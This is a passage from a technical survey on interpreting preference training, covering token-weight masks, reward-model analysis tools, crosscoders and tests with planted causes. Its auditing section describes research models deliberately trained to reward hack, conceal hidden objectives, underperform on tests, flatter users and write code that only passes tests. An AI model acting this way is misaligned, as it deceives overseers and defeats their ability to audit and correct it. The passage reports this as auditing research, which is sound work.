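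No published experiment seems to have tested whether the masks can separate chosen from rejected responses by themselves. This can't fully explain the results for film reviews, because one version of SparsePO wrote reviews that the sentiment classifier scored higher than those from plain DPO. However, Christopoulou and colleagues abandoned separate masks for chosen and rejected responses because the masks overfitted, as one would expect if they could separate the responses by themselves. A simple test would be to compare how often the trained model ranks new pairs correctly with and without the mask. If it ranked them well only with the mask, the mask would be separating the responses. One could also repeat Jacovi and Goldberg's test by trying to predict whether a response was chosen using only its weights.

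The "Iran" problem applies more directly here. A hidden state contains information about earlier words, so "disappointed" could get a high weight because "Iran" came before it. Features that only determine which other features matter are also a problem. If raters prefer a refusal only when the request is harmful, the request determines which words count, but SparsePO gives the request no weight because it weights only the response.

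Interlocking could occur too, though the proof by Yu and colleagues concerns all-or-nothing selections and doesn't cover SparsePO's continuous weights. Training doesn't act directly on a word with zero weight, so its log-ratio may stay small. If it is 0.1 while another word's is 2, raising the second word's weight widens the gap 20 times as fast, so training would do little to shift the mask to the first word. But a masked word's log-ratio can still grow when training on other words changes the parameters they share, so SparsePO could escape interlocking in a way that isn't possible in the two-sentence example. The film-review masks did change a great deal during training. With large values of β, however, both masks stayed sparse and the model learned much less. To test for interlocking, one could start several runs with masks that favour different words and check whether the runs end up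 with the same mask.

Christopoulou and colleagues compared the learned mask with random weights between 0 and 1, using a small Pythia model. The learned mask averaged 8.14 on reasoning and instruction-following benchmarks, and the random weights averaged 7.51. The learned mask's lead came almost entirely from the instruction-following benchmarks. Its average ranged from 7.46 to 8.14 depending on weight decay alone. A learned mask of only zeros and ones, the version most like a select-then-predict model, averaged 7.01, which is lower than the random weights.

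## What post-hoc tools find in preference data, reward models and trained models

A rater who likes long answers, a friendly tone or bullet points is responding to the whole text, so a heat map of token weights can't show that preference at any single token. Researchers have built post-hoc tools that can find it in the preference data, in a reward model or in the finished language model. These tools address what raters preferred, what changed in the model and how it will behave in new cases. They don't show which tokens the loss acted on, and the weights remain the better evidence for that.

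### Patterns in the preference data

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, look for patterns in the pairs without deciding in advance what to look for. They turn each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a list of numbers into a few recurring parts, describes each difference with 32 features, about four of which are active in a typical pair. They give GPT-5 five pairs in which a feature is strong, and it writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the results don't match the feature's values for those pairs.

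The raters' choices enter only in the last step, a regression for each feature:

P(A chosen) = σ(a + b × feature + c × difference in word count).

The word count is there because raters often prefer longer answers, and a feature that merely comes with length would otherwise look important. These are some of the results for public datasets, with length held constant:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate, in points | Share of pairs with the feature |
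|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena, votes by chatbot users | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| Community Alignment, conversations about values | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Slang and informal language | +7 | 10% |

Headings and lists are made of many line breaks, asterisks and hash signs, none of which matters much alone. The frequency mask described earlier gives the asterisks for bold text a weight of zero, so its heat map would omit part of a 19-point preference.

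The features still don't fully explain the raters' choices. They predict those choices with an average AUC of 0.672 across the datasets, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data (guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1). They capture 93 percent of the reward model's advantage over guessing on LMArena but only 30 percent on HH-RLHF.

They are also correlations. Movva and colleagues read the pairs behind the sustainability result and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. A dislike of environmental advice seems a less likely explanation, because 75 percent of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A model trained on the data could still learn to avoid the subject, because it can pick up a feature that wasn't the raters' reason for their choices.

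A comparison with raters' own explanations helps make the features more credible than most token weights. In Community Alignment, some raters wrote down why they chose a response. A judge model matched about 60 percent of these explanations to at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with about a third for four random inactive ones. People often misreport their reasons, but no comparable check seems to exist for token weights.

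In the other test, Movva and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model again. Its accuracy on a set of safety questions rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent, where guessing would give 25, and its other scores hardly changed. The original reward model had therefore learned from those pairs to prefer unsafe answers. However, a simple search for phrases such as "I can't help" might have found many of the same pairs, so the test is better evidence that refusals matter than that an autoencoder is needed.

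The method takes little compute. It embeds every response and, for 32 features, uses at least 9,600 short judgements by a language model to check the descriptions.

### Written principles

Another approach summarizes the choices as a list of rules. Constitutional AI uses written principles to produce preference labels, and *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) works backwards from the labels to the principles. A language model takes a pair and the rater's choice and generates rules that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method merges similar rules, uses a model to apply each rule to every pair, and keeps the rules whose correct decisions most outnumber their incorrect ones. To test the final list, a judge model uses it to predict choices in new pairs.

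GPT-4o predicted human raters' choices in the AlpacaEval dataset about as well without the list of principles as with it. High agreement on ordinary data is therefore weak evidence for the principles, because GPT-4o's default choices already largely match the raters'. A better test reversed every label, so that those default choices would usually be wrong. GPT-4o then matched 27 percent of the labels without a list and 66 percent with a list derived from 65 pairs, so the principles clearly contained information about the choices.

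It is less clear how much of the decision these lists determine. Suppose a list includes "prefer concise answers" and "prefer thorough answers", and one reply to the museum question is "It is closed" while the other adds the opening hours for the whole week. The list doesn't determine which reply should win, so the judge has to decide.

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on the original method, measured this problem in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*. They applied the same principles in two ways, with a judge model and with a majority vote in which each principle counts once. The two procedures chose the same response in only 73.4 percent of pairs. Models also differed in how they applied a single principle. When two models both judged a principle relevant, they agreed on which response it favoured about 72 percent of the time, compared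 with 80.5 percent for one model run twice.

Clifford and colleagues then discarded weak principles early and rewrote borderline ones. This raised agreement between the judge and the majority vote to 78.4 percent, but the judge's accuracy rose only from 64.5 to 65.5 percent. They also found that lists of principles with quite different content could predict the choices equally well. Written principles thus have the same ambiguity as token rewards, though they are easier to believe because each one reads like a reason.

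The method can also miss strong preferences. Movva and colleagues compared it with their own method and found that 43 of their 50 features were statistically significant predictors of choices, compared with 28 of its 50 principles. None of its principles for LMArena mentioned the preference for unsafe answers or for headings and lists.

### Dividing a reward model's score

A reward model may learn something other than what the raters wanted, so some tools study it directly. The closest to a token heat map uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to divide a reward model's score among the tokens, phrases or sentences of a response. The method blanks out parts of the text, scores what is left, and averages how much each part adds to the score over every order in which the parts could be added.

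The table shows the credit each word gets in a two-word answer, "Sorry, closed", that scores 4. It uses two made-up sets of scores for the incomplete answers and counts an empty answer as 0.

| Score for "Sorry" alone | Score for "closed" alone | Credit for "Sorry" | Credit for "closed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

In the first row, "Sorry" adds 1 if it comes first and 2 if it comes after "closed", which averages 1.5. The credits add up to 4 in both rows, but a different word gets more credit in each. The rows differ only in how the reward model scores an answer with a word missing, and its training data contains few such answers.

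Shapley values are the only way of dividing a reward among tokens that satisfies a short list of fairness conditions, which makes them easier to defend than attention weights. *ShapE-GRPO* (2026) criticises many other methods for lacking a uniquely justified rule. But Shapley values are unique only once someone has chosen how to score texts with missing parts. Cao and colleagues would ideally fill each gap with many continuations from the language model and average the scores, but in practice they fill it with blank spaces.

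Unlike a token weight, the credit can be negative, so it can show that a word lowered the reward model's score. But a preference for length would be hard to see, because it would appear as a little credit on every word. Each additional part also doubles the number of scores needed for an exact calculation. Twenty tokens require about a million, so Cao and colleagues group words into phrases or sentences and approximate the result.

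Cao and colleagues designed the credits for training, and they report faster learning and higher final rewards than with attention-based credit. This is weak evidence that the credits are right, because they prove that dividing the score this way leaves the optimal model unchanged, which would also be true of the credits in either row of the table.

### Rewriting the response

Changing a response's tone and scoring it again can show whether a reward model rewards a certain tone. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, a 2024 paper, takes this approach, using a language model to edit responses along named attributes and checking which edits reverse which of two responses the reward model scores higher. For some pairs, there may be no such edit.

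The edits can also change too much. A language model that makes a negative film review positive will often correct the spelling at the same time, and the reward model may be responding to the spelling. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) propose a correction in *RATE*, which is to rewrite the text a second time and compare the two rewrites with each other. In this made-up example, a positive tone is worth 0.5 and correct spelling is worth 1:

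| Version | Tone | Spelling | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Negative | Errors | 2.0 |
| First rewrite | Positive | Correct | 3.5 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Negative | Correct | 3.0 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of 1.5, three times the true value. Comparing the two rewrites gives the true value, 0.5, because both are spelled correctly.

Reber and colleagues rewrote HH-RLHF responses to the opposite sentiment and back again. If nothing else had changed, ArmoRM should have given the final responses their original rewards, but the rewards shifted noticeably. Their proof that the double rewrite gives the right average effect of an attribute assumes that the side effects of rewriting don't depend on its direction and that they add to the reward independently of the attribute. If the language model writes longer sentences whenever it makes a response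 positive, the estimate still includes the effect of length.

This is the most direct way to measure a preference for tone or format, and it needs only two rewrites and two scores per response. However, it measures the reward model's preferences, which match the raters' only as far as the reward model learned them. It also requires someone to name the attribute first, so it can't reveal a preference nobody has thought of. *BiasReducer* (2026), a method for correcting reward models, starts from seven such attributes, chosen because earlier work had found that reward models respond to features like length, formatting, confidence and agreement.

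*RewardExplainer* (2026) tries to avoid this limit by generating possible explanations for individual pairs and keeping those that hold up when tested on edited responses. From 50 pairs scored by one reward model, it found six superficial features that the model seemed to reward. It then added these features to rejected responses without improving their substance, and trained reward models on the edited responses to make the models less sensitive to such features. Fifty pairs should be enough to find common features, but a feature that appears in 1 percent of pairs would be missing from about 60 percent of samples that size.

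Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to look for unnamed preferences inside the reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the score from an autoencoder's features, and GPT-4o describes each feature from the texts that activate it. The forum post *interpreting preference models w sparse autoencoders* reports that some features failed when tested and that its method did not find everything that affected the reward.

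### Scoring every possible answer

Reward models are fast enough to score every possible one-token answer to a question. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten public reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies have about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2. They include words that never occur in the preference data and so have no token weights.

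The reward models' rankings differed from each other and even more from people's. Christian and colleagues based the human ranking on 1.8 million choices that visitors to a website had made between pairs of things, people and concepts, and had the reward models rank the same items. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) averaged 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the human ranking. One of the largest gaps was for "Black people", which came around 200th of more than 7,000 items in the human ranking and around 6,600th on average in the reward models' rankings.

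Christian and colleagues suggest that training against harmful content may have caused this gap, because words for groups of people often occur in abusive text. If so, the reward models learned to penalise these words for their association with abuse, a side effect that a heat map of the training responses would probably not reveal. The human ranking is an imperfect standard, since the site's visitors were not a representative sample and also saw pictures.

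The reward models also tended to score common words higher. When the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, eight of the ten models gave significantly higher scores to more frequent words, even after Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive or negative the words were. Word frequency is not a human value, so they suspect this bias came from the language models on which the reward models were built.

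The rankings describe the reward model exactly for the question asked, but they may not describe it as well in other cases. People rarely ask a chatbot for one-word answers, and the score for "love" alone may be a poor guide to the score for a paragraph that mentions love. With the Llama vocabulary, there are about 16 billion two-token answers to score. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used a search guided by gradients, which can miss the highest- and lowest-scoring ones.

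A follow-up traces some of the differences to the starting model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same preference data with the same settings. The Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement higher, while the Gemma versions ranked words about relationships higher. The gap narrowed early in training and then levelled off, and removing most of it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs. Models built on Qwen, another family, still differed from both after that many pairs.

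This result limits any explanation that uses only the training data or the loss, including those based on features, principles or token weights. The raters and the loss were the same for both reward models, so they can't explain why the models disagree.

### Comparing the probabilities of two models

The implicit token reward shows how a language model's probabilities changed, but when applied to the whole vocabulary, it can give high scores to tokens the model almost never produces. Suppose training raises a nonsense token's probability from one in a billion to one in a million, and raises "closed" from 0.2 to 0.4. The log-ratio is 6.9 for the nonsense token and 0.69 for "closed", although a user would notice only the second change.

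The 2026 paper by Christian and colleagues corrects for this by multiplying the log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

score = ½ × (p + q) × log(p/q).

With β set to 1, "closed" now scores about 0.21 and the nonsense token about 0.0000035.

Christian and colleagues used the score to compare the chat versions of Gemma and Llama on the question about the greatest thing ever. Among words, "Freedom" scored furthest towards Llama and "Love" furthest towards Gemma. The two asterisks that begin bold text scored even further towards Gemma than "Love" did, so the largest difference on that side was in formatting.

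The calculation needs only one pass through each model per prompt. It would suit comparing a reference model with the same model after DPO, where it could show directly how the prediction of the next word changed. But it covers only the prompts someone tries, and it doesn't show what inside the model produces the change.

### Comparing the insides of two models

A crosscoder compares the activations of two models, the numbers that pass between their layers as they process text. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced it in 2024. It learns one dictionary of concepts, or latents, for both models. When both read the same text, latent j has a single strength f(j), usually zero, but a separate direction in each model:

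activation in the base model ≈ sum of f(j) × d_base(j) + a constant,

activation in the chat model ≈ sum of f(j) × d_chat(j) + a constant.

If a latent's direction has a length of 2 in the chat model and 0 in the base model, the concept seems to have appeared during training. If both lengths are 2, the models share the concept.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that many of these apparently new concepts were already in the base model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* traces the error to the crosscoder's loss, which keeps the dictionary sparse by penalising the lengths of each latent's two directions, one for each model. Suppose a concept contributes 2 to the chat model's activation and 0.3 to the base model's, and the penalty is 0.6 per unit of length. The lengths that minimise squared error plus the penalty are 1.7 for the chat model and exactly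 0 for the base model, so the concept looks unique to the chat model even though the base model has a weaker version of it.

A latent can also look new because the crosscoder represents the same concept with other latents in the base model. To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues measure how well a supposedly new latent explains the base model's activations if it can be rescaled. In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, most of the 3,176 latents that the original method classed as chat-only failed this test. A version of the crosscoder that keeps only the strongest latents and doesn't penalize length largely avoided the problem.

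The original method neatly separated concepts into old, new and shared, but it did so partly because of its penalty, so the explanation was plausible but not faithful. The penalty described earlier, for every token a mask keeps, can mislead in the same way.

With the corrected version, Minder and colleagues found latents that activate when a user states something false, asks about the model's feelings, or makes different kinds of harmful request. To test whether the latents affect behaviour, they fed the base model's activations into the upper layers of the chat model, then added what the crosscoder had captured of the chat model. The addition removed 59 percent of the KL divergence from the chat model's normal output over full responses, and 78 percent over nine tokens near the start. Adding only the more chat-specific half of the top 3,176 latents removed 50 percent over those early tokens,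 compared with 6 percent for the other half.

Over full responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reduced the divergence slightly more than the part it captured. A list of readable latents could therefore leave out half or more of what training changed, and readers couldn't tell from the list that anything was missing.

About 40 percent of the latents unique to the chat model respond mainly to the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. DPO's token weights apply only to the response, so they can't reveal changes in how a model processes the marker before it. Those changes matter, because restoring the chat model's activations at the markers alone worked about as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the latents.

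A crosscoder needs access to both models' activations and a large amount of text. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained theirs on 100 million pairs of activations. They reserved part of the dictionary for each model because the usual loss favours concepts that help to describe both. In a test on artificial data with 102 concepts unique to one model or the other, their version recovered more of these concepts than the standard one but also raised more false alarms. They accept this for safety work because missing a dangerous change is worse than checking a harmless one.

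Reserving entries fixes a latent's length in the other model at zero, so the length is no longer evidence that the concept is unique. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore tested uniqueness separately, by translating each latent into the other model and checking whether it had the same effect there. They also strengthened and weakened individual latents. In Qwen3-8B, changing one latent increased or decreased censorship on Chinese political topics, which is better evidence about the model's behaviour than a description of the texts that activate the latent.

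*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts the method to narrow fine-tuning, where the two models differ much less. Preference training may often be such a case. The comparison by Minder and colleagues covers all the training that turned the base model into a chat model, so it can't separate the effect of preference pairs from that of example answers. That would require comparing the reference model with the same model after preference training. Even then, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge, a crosscoder can't show whether a latent represents a new concept or one the model already had and now uses in different situations.

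## Tests in which the right answer is known

Most tests of an explanation have no correct answer to compare it with. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true weight of each token in TIS-DPO, so they asked GPT-4 to pick out the important tokens and compared its picks with their own weights. The version with two DPO runs gave GPT-4's picks an average weight of 0.947, while the version with contrasting prompts gave them 0.515. But GPT-4 chose its tokens by reading the responses, so it may have picked the words any reader would pick, whether or not those words decided the rater's choice.

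Experimenters can avoid this problem by building a known cause into the data or the model, confirming that the model relies on it, and checking whether the explanation identifies it. An explanation that is plausible but wrong will fail this test.

### Features planted in data

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical network that learns to detect cancer from X-rays. Some of the images come from a cancer centre that stamps the time in a corner, so the network could learn to recognise the stamp instead of the disease. If a heat map highlights the lungs, there is no way to tell from ordinary data whether the network ignored the stamp or the heat map is wrong.

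Zhou and colleagues weaken the link between the original image and its label, because a network could otherwise ignore a stamp added to every positive image and use the medical signs. They keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, so a model that ignores the stamp can't expect an accuracy above the larger of r and 1 − r. If r is 0.5, a model with 95 percent accuracy must be using the stamp. They found that a 2020 test by Adebayo and others lacked this safeguard. That test paired dogs and birds with matching backgrounds, with the background as the right answer, but a network could do just as well from the animals alone.

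Zhou and colleagues also count the empty corner of an unstamped image as part of the right answer, because a network can use the absence of a stamp. The score for a heat map is

share = (sum of absolute attribution inside the planted area) / (sum over the whole image).

In one study, researchers trained 100 networks to tell similar bird species apart, but they assigned the labels at random and added an artifact, such as a watermark or blurring, to the positive images. Seventy networks exceeded 95 percent accuracy, which required relying on the artifact, so a correct heat map for them would place close to 100 percent of its highlighting there. SHAP did best of the five attribution methods, with an average of 69 percent. Random highlighting would have scored about 40 percent, because the artifacts covered that much of the image on average. The maps were often better at showing the presence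 of a watermark than its absence. For most combinations of method and artifact, the maps also barely changed as the networks came to rely more on the artifact during training.

For text, Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and "a" in those labeled negative. In two harder versions, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, and those in the other half were distractors. The classifiers were right more than 97 percent of the time, so they must have used the planted articles. The table gives averages over 11 training runs.

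| Articles that matched the label | Their share of the words | Their share of attention | Distractors' share of the words | Distractors' share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7.9% | 10.3% | None | None |
| First half only | 4.1% | 15.9% | 3.8% | 5.9% |
| Second half only | 3.8% | 12.0% | 4.1% | 12.6% |

In the last row, the distractors got as much attention as the words that decided the label. The results also varied greatly between runs. In one run of the second version, nearly all the attention to articles fell on the right ones, but this did not happen again when Zhou and colleagues repeated the training.

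The select-then-predict classifiers of Lei and colleagues and of Bastings and colleagues did much better in the simple version, where they selected the articles almost perfectly in all but one setting. With distractors, they still selected almost only articles, but the design by Lei and colleagues in particular missed some of the right ones and included some wrong ones. A learned mask of token weights could likewise select the right kind of word in the wrong place. A reader would have trouble noticing this error, because a highlighted "sorry" looks equally sensible wherever it appears.

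### Models with planted behaviours

The planted answer can also be a behaviour of the finished model. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to exploit flaws in how training scores answers (reward hacking) and to conceal that it did so. Four teams of people then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, contrast this with a similar exercise in which access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperform on tests.

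Human teams can't repeat an audit once they have learned the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and gave it 56 models to investigate, all based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, deferring to users who are wrong, or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrate it, and half from documents that describe it. They then trained all the models not to confess, either with examples of evasive answers or with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from good and bad answers without needing them in pairs. They checked that every model still showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama.

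The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, can chat with the model and use one other tool. At the end, it makes ten guesses, and a judge model checks whether any is right. In the table, "helper" means a second model that writes many varied prompts for the tool.

| Tool in addition to chat | Access to the model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper | Input without the chat format | 58.0% |
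| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | Control of the chat format | 53.2% |
| Completing an answer that the agent has begun, with a helper | Control of the start of the answer | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | As above | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Summaries of test conversations by Petri, an automated auditor | Chat | 30.9% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | Internal activations | 22.3% |

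The three best tools need no access to the model's internal activations. Tools that use activations, such as sparse autoencoders, helped mainly with models trained on documents and on examples of concealment. These tools raised the average success rate for those models from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. With KTO-trained models, they did worse on average than chat alone.

The success rates also depend on how the experimenters planted the behaviour. Having the model continue raw text worked in 86.6 percent of audits of models that had learned from documents and practised concealment on examples. This rate is less impressive because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour may simply produce more of them. For models that had learned from conversations and then had KTO training, the average success rate was 22.2 percent, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. None of the 56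 models acquired its behaviour from preference pairs. KTO was the closest to preference training, so the overall figure of 58 percent may be too optimistic for a preference-trained model. The agent also had no heat map of token weights, so the audits didn't test how well one would work.

Deference to users, the behaviour most like the sycophancy in OLMo 3, was hard to find through chat. The agent identified it in 17 of 64 audits with chat alone and in 41 with Petri's summaries. Overall, however, the summaries lowered the success rate, partly because the agent relied on them instead of exploring for itself.

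A tool can also provide the right evidence without leading the agent to the right answer. One planted behaviour was to write programs that pass specific tests without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The autoencoder did help with a planted bias against AI regulation. It revealed features about AI governance, and the agent found the bias in 8 of 16 audits, compared with 1 of 16 without the tool. With each of three other tools, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16. Someone reading a heat map of token weights would face the same difficulty, because even if the right words were highlighted, they would still have to infer the preference behind them.

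In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) planted secret facts in language models. One model gives advice that assumes the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. Before testing any tool, they confirmed that the models used their secrets about as well as a model that had the secret in its prompt. An AI auditor guessed the secrets best when it could write the beginning of the model's answer. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which reads off the model's next-word predictions at an intermediate layer, also helped consistently, but less.

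Another of their models gives hints about a secret word that never appears in its training data. If someone had trained such a model with token weights, the heat map could have highlighted the hints but not the word.

### Token credit with a known reason

Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, tested whether log-ratios indicate a known concept. They wanted to score a statement token by token from each person's point of view. To represent a person, they gave Llama 3.1 8B a short profile, such as "User time profile: morning", and used the log-ratio to compare its output with that of the same model given an empty profile. They did not train the model, so the log-ratio shows the effect of the prompt.

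They then wrote two versions of a sentence that differed in a word related to the profile. For the morning profile, the meal was spaghetti in one version and pancakes in the other. The measure for each token is

D(t) = | log[p(t)/q(t)] in version 1 − log[p(t)/q(t)] in version 2 |,

where p is the model with the profile and q the model without it. They converted D to a Z-score, which shows how many standard deviations a token lies above the average for its sentence.

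| Profile | Words swapped | Z-score |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian | chicken / tofu | 2.69 |
| Lives in a cold climate | beach / mountains | 1.78 |
| Lives in a cold climate | surf / ski | 3.31 |
| Morning | spaghetti / pancakes | 4.26 |
| Favours stricter gun control | less / more | 2.09 |

The highest scores fell on the swapped words, as they should. The largest possible Z-score in the pancake sentence, which has about 24 tokens, is just under 5, so nearly all of the change was at the swapped word.

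However, the test makes this result easy to get. Every token before the swap has a D of exactly zero, because the two versions are identical up to that point. In the pancake sentence, this applies to more than half the tokens. Two different words will also usually have different log-ratios, even if the profile is unrelated to them. A control could keep the morning profile and change "phone" to "laptop" later in the sentence. If that swap also had a high Z-score, the measure would be detecting changed words rather than relevant ones. The control would also need to compare the raw values of D, since a Z-score is relative to the rest of the sentence. D also ignores direction, so it would be just as large if the morning profile had made spaghetti more likely. The results therefore support using log-ratios from prompted models, but they are only weak evidence about the log-ratios that preference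 training produces.

*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* comes closer to a planted answer for token weights. As described earlier, this reinforcement learning method scores each token by how much the model's prediction changes without the information from the program that checks the reward. When there are several rewards, it leaves out one program's information at a time and keeps the rest. The change is the token's relevance to that reward, and the token's weight is

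w(t) = 0.5 + 0.5 × relevance(t) / average relevance in the response.

A token with four times the average relevance gets a weight of 2.5, and one with no relevance gets 0.5.

For some instructions, the right location is known because the program reads only one part of the response. If the instruction is to end with a given phrase, for example, the program reads that phrase. The paper measures how much of the relevance falls on the right part in 192 responses from each of two models. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

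| Instruction | Relevance on the part the program reads | That part's share of the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| End with a given phrase | 39.6% | 4.4% |
| Put the response in quotation marks | 12.3% | 1.1% |
| Include a keyword | 8.6% | 2.7% |
| Use bullet points | 89.4% | 86.3% |
| All instructions the response followed | 27.6% | 10.1% |
| All instructions the response broke | 17.7% | 9.5% |

The method clearly does better than equal weights, which would put 4.4 percent of the relevance on the final phrase, but most of the relevance still falls on other parts of the response. Some of that may be correct, since a model has to lead up to a closing phrase. For bullet points, the program reads nearly the whole response, so the test can hardly distinguish the method's relevance from equal weights.

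The paper also shuffles the weights among the tokens of each response. This test still seems to be missing for methods that train on preference pairs. On database queries, average accuracy was 73.15 percent with the original weights, 71.03 percent with shuffled weights and 71.55 percent with equal weights, so the gain depended on which weight each token received.

This is the best evidence so far that token weights can identify the words responsible for a reward. But the method is given each program's criterion as text, which a preference pair doesn't provide, so it only has to locate the criterion's effects. According to the paper, rewards such as response length can't be traced to particular tokens, so the method leaves their credit equal across tokens.

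### Answers that are only partly known

In some experiments on preference training, part of the right answer is known. Dutulescu and colleagues show GAW-PO's weights for three rejected responses and list the errors in each. In one response, which wrongly classifies two metal oxides as strongly basic, the word "acid" gets a low weight where it is correct and a high weight where it is wrong, so the weights depend on more than the word itself. In another, which wrongly puts its answer inside a code block, the opening mark gets a high weight and the closing mark a lower one. The errors are real and easy to check, but they were not planted, and three examples are too few to show how often an error gets a low weight.

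In other tasks, the output format determines which tokens matter. *TAB-PO* (2026) trains models to extract labels and relations from text in a fixed format, where most tokens are punctuation and field names. The tokens that decide whether an answer is correct make up about 20.0 percent of the output in one dataset and 13.4 percent in another. The method gives these tokens a preset extra weight, so it doesn't test whether learned weights would also be higher for them. One could test this on the same data by training SparsePO without the list of important tokens and then comparing its mask with the list.

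Zhu and colleagues plant wrong labels to study PORT. In one setting, they flip each label with a fixed probability. In another, they are more likely to flip a label when the two responses are closer in quality. They therefore know which pairs have the wrong label, but not which word in a response should have decided the choice.

In SparsePO's film-review experiment, Christopoulou and colleagues used a sentiment classifier to score two continuations of each review and marked the more positive one as chosen. We therefore know that the general reason for each choice was sentiment.

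The right answer for individual tokens is still unknown in this experiment, because the classifier is a neural network and nobody chose the words it responds to. The rule also requires only that one score be higher than the other, so if two enthusiastic continuations score 0.98 and 0.97, the difference may come from a word that few readers would connect with sentiment. A mask that highlighted "watch it again" would look right but could be wrong for that pair. Christopoulou and colleagues judged their masks by reading example sentences, which can't reveal such a mistake. Replacing the classifier with a fixed list of words would make the right tokens known.

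### The missing test for learned token weights

No published study seems to have planted a known preference, trained a model with learned token weights and checked whether the weights recover the preference.

The method of Zhou and colleagues would be easy to adapt to preference training. One could take pairs of responses, choose each winner by coin toss, and insert "perhaps" into the winner and "maybe" into the loser at random positions. "Large" and "big" could serve as distractors, with one inserted into each response regardless of which won. Only "perhaps" and "maybe" would then predict the label. If the trained model ranked 95 percent of new pairs correctly, it must have learned from these words, and the weights should be higher on them than on the distractors.

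The frequency mask and AttentionPO could pass only by luck, because their weights don't use the preference labels. TIS-DPO with two DPO runs should do well, because its two contrasting models would differ most on the planted words. SparsePO could also favour these words, since weighting them would widen the gap between the responses, but its mask could select other tokens first. In a harder version, "perhaps" would decide the winner only in the first half of a response, which would test whether the weights distinguish between occurrences of the same word.

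One objection is that such data are too artificial. *AttributionLab* (2023), which tests attribution methods on fully synthetic data, acknowledges that its settings may look primitive compared with real ones, but argues that they allow a thorough check before anyone relies on a method. The objection matters more if the weights pass the test, because real preferences rarely depend on a single word. It is a weak defence of weights that fail, since weights that miss the only word that matters are unlikely to do better on ordinary conversations.

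## What models learn beyond the weighted tokens

If a set of learned weights passed the test with "perhaps" and "maybe", developers would have an accurate record of which tokens the loss pushed on, how hard and in which direction. But in several experiments, even a perfect record of the weights would not have shown what the training did to the model.

### Likelihood displacement

The simplest of these experiments, in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trains a model on one prompt at a time with one-word answers. Each prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement. The model first trains briefly on the chosen answer, then undergoes DPO using, for example, "No" as the chosen answer and "Never" as the rejected one. Likelihood displacement occurs when the chosen answer becomes less probable even as the loss falls. The table gives the largest drops in the chosen answer's probability during training,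 averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen answer | Answers with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None (other spellings of "yes" gained) |

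For the first row, a perfect record would show "No" pushed up and "Never" pushed down. It would not include "Yes", which is in neither response. A better weighting scheme couldn't change this, since each response has only one token to weight.

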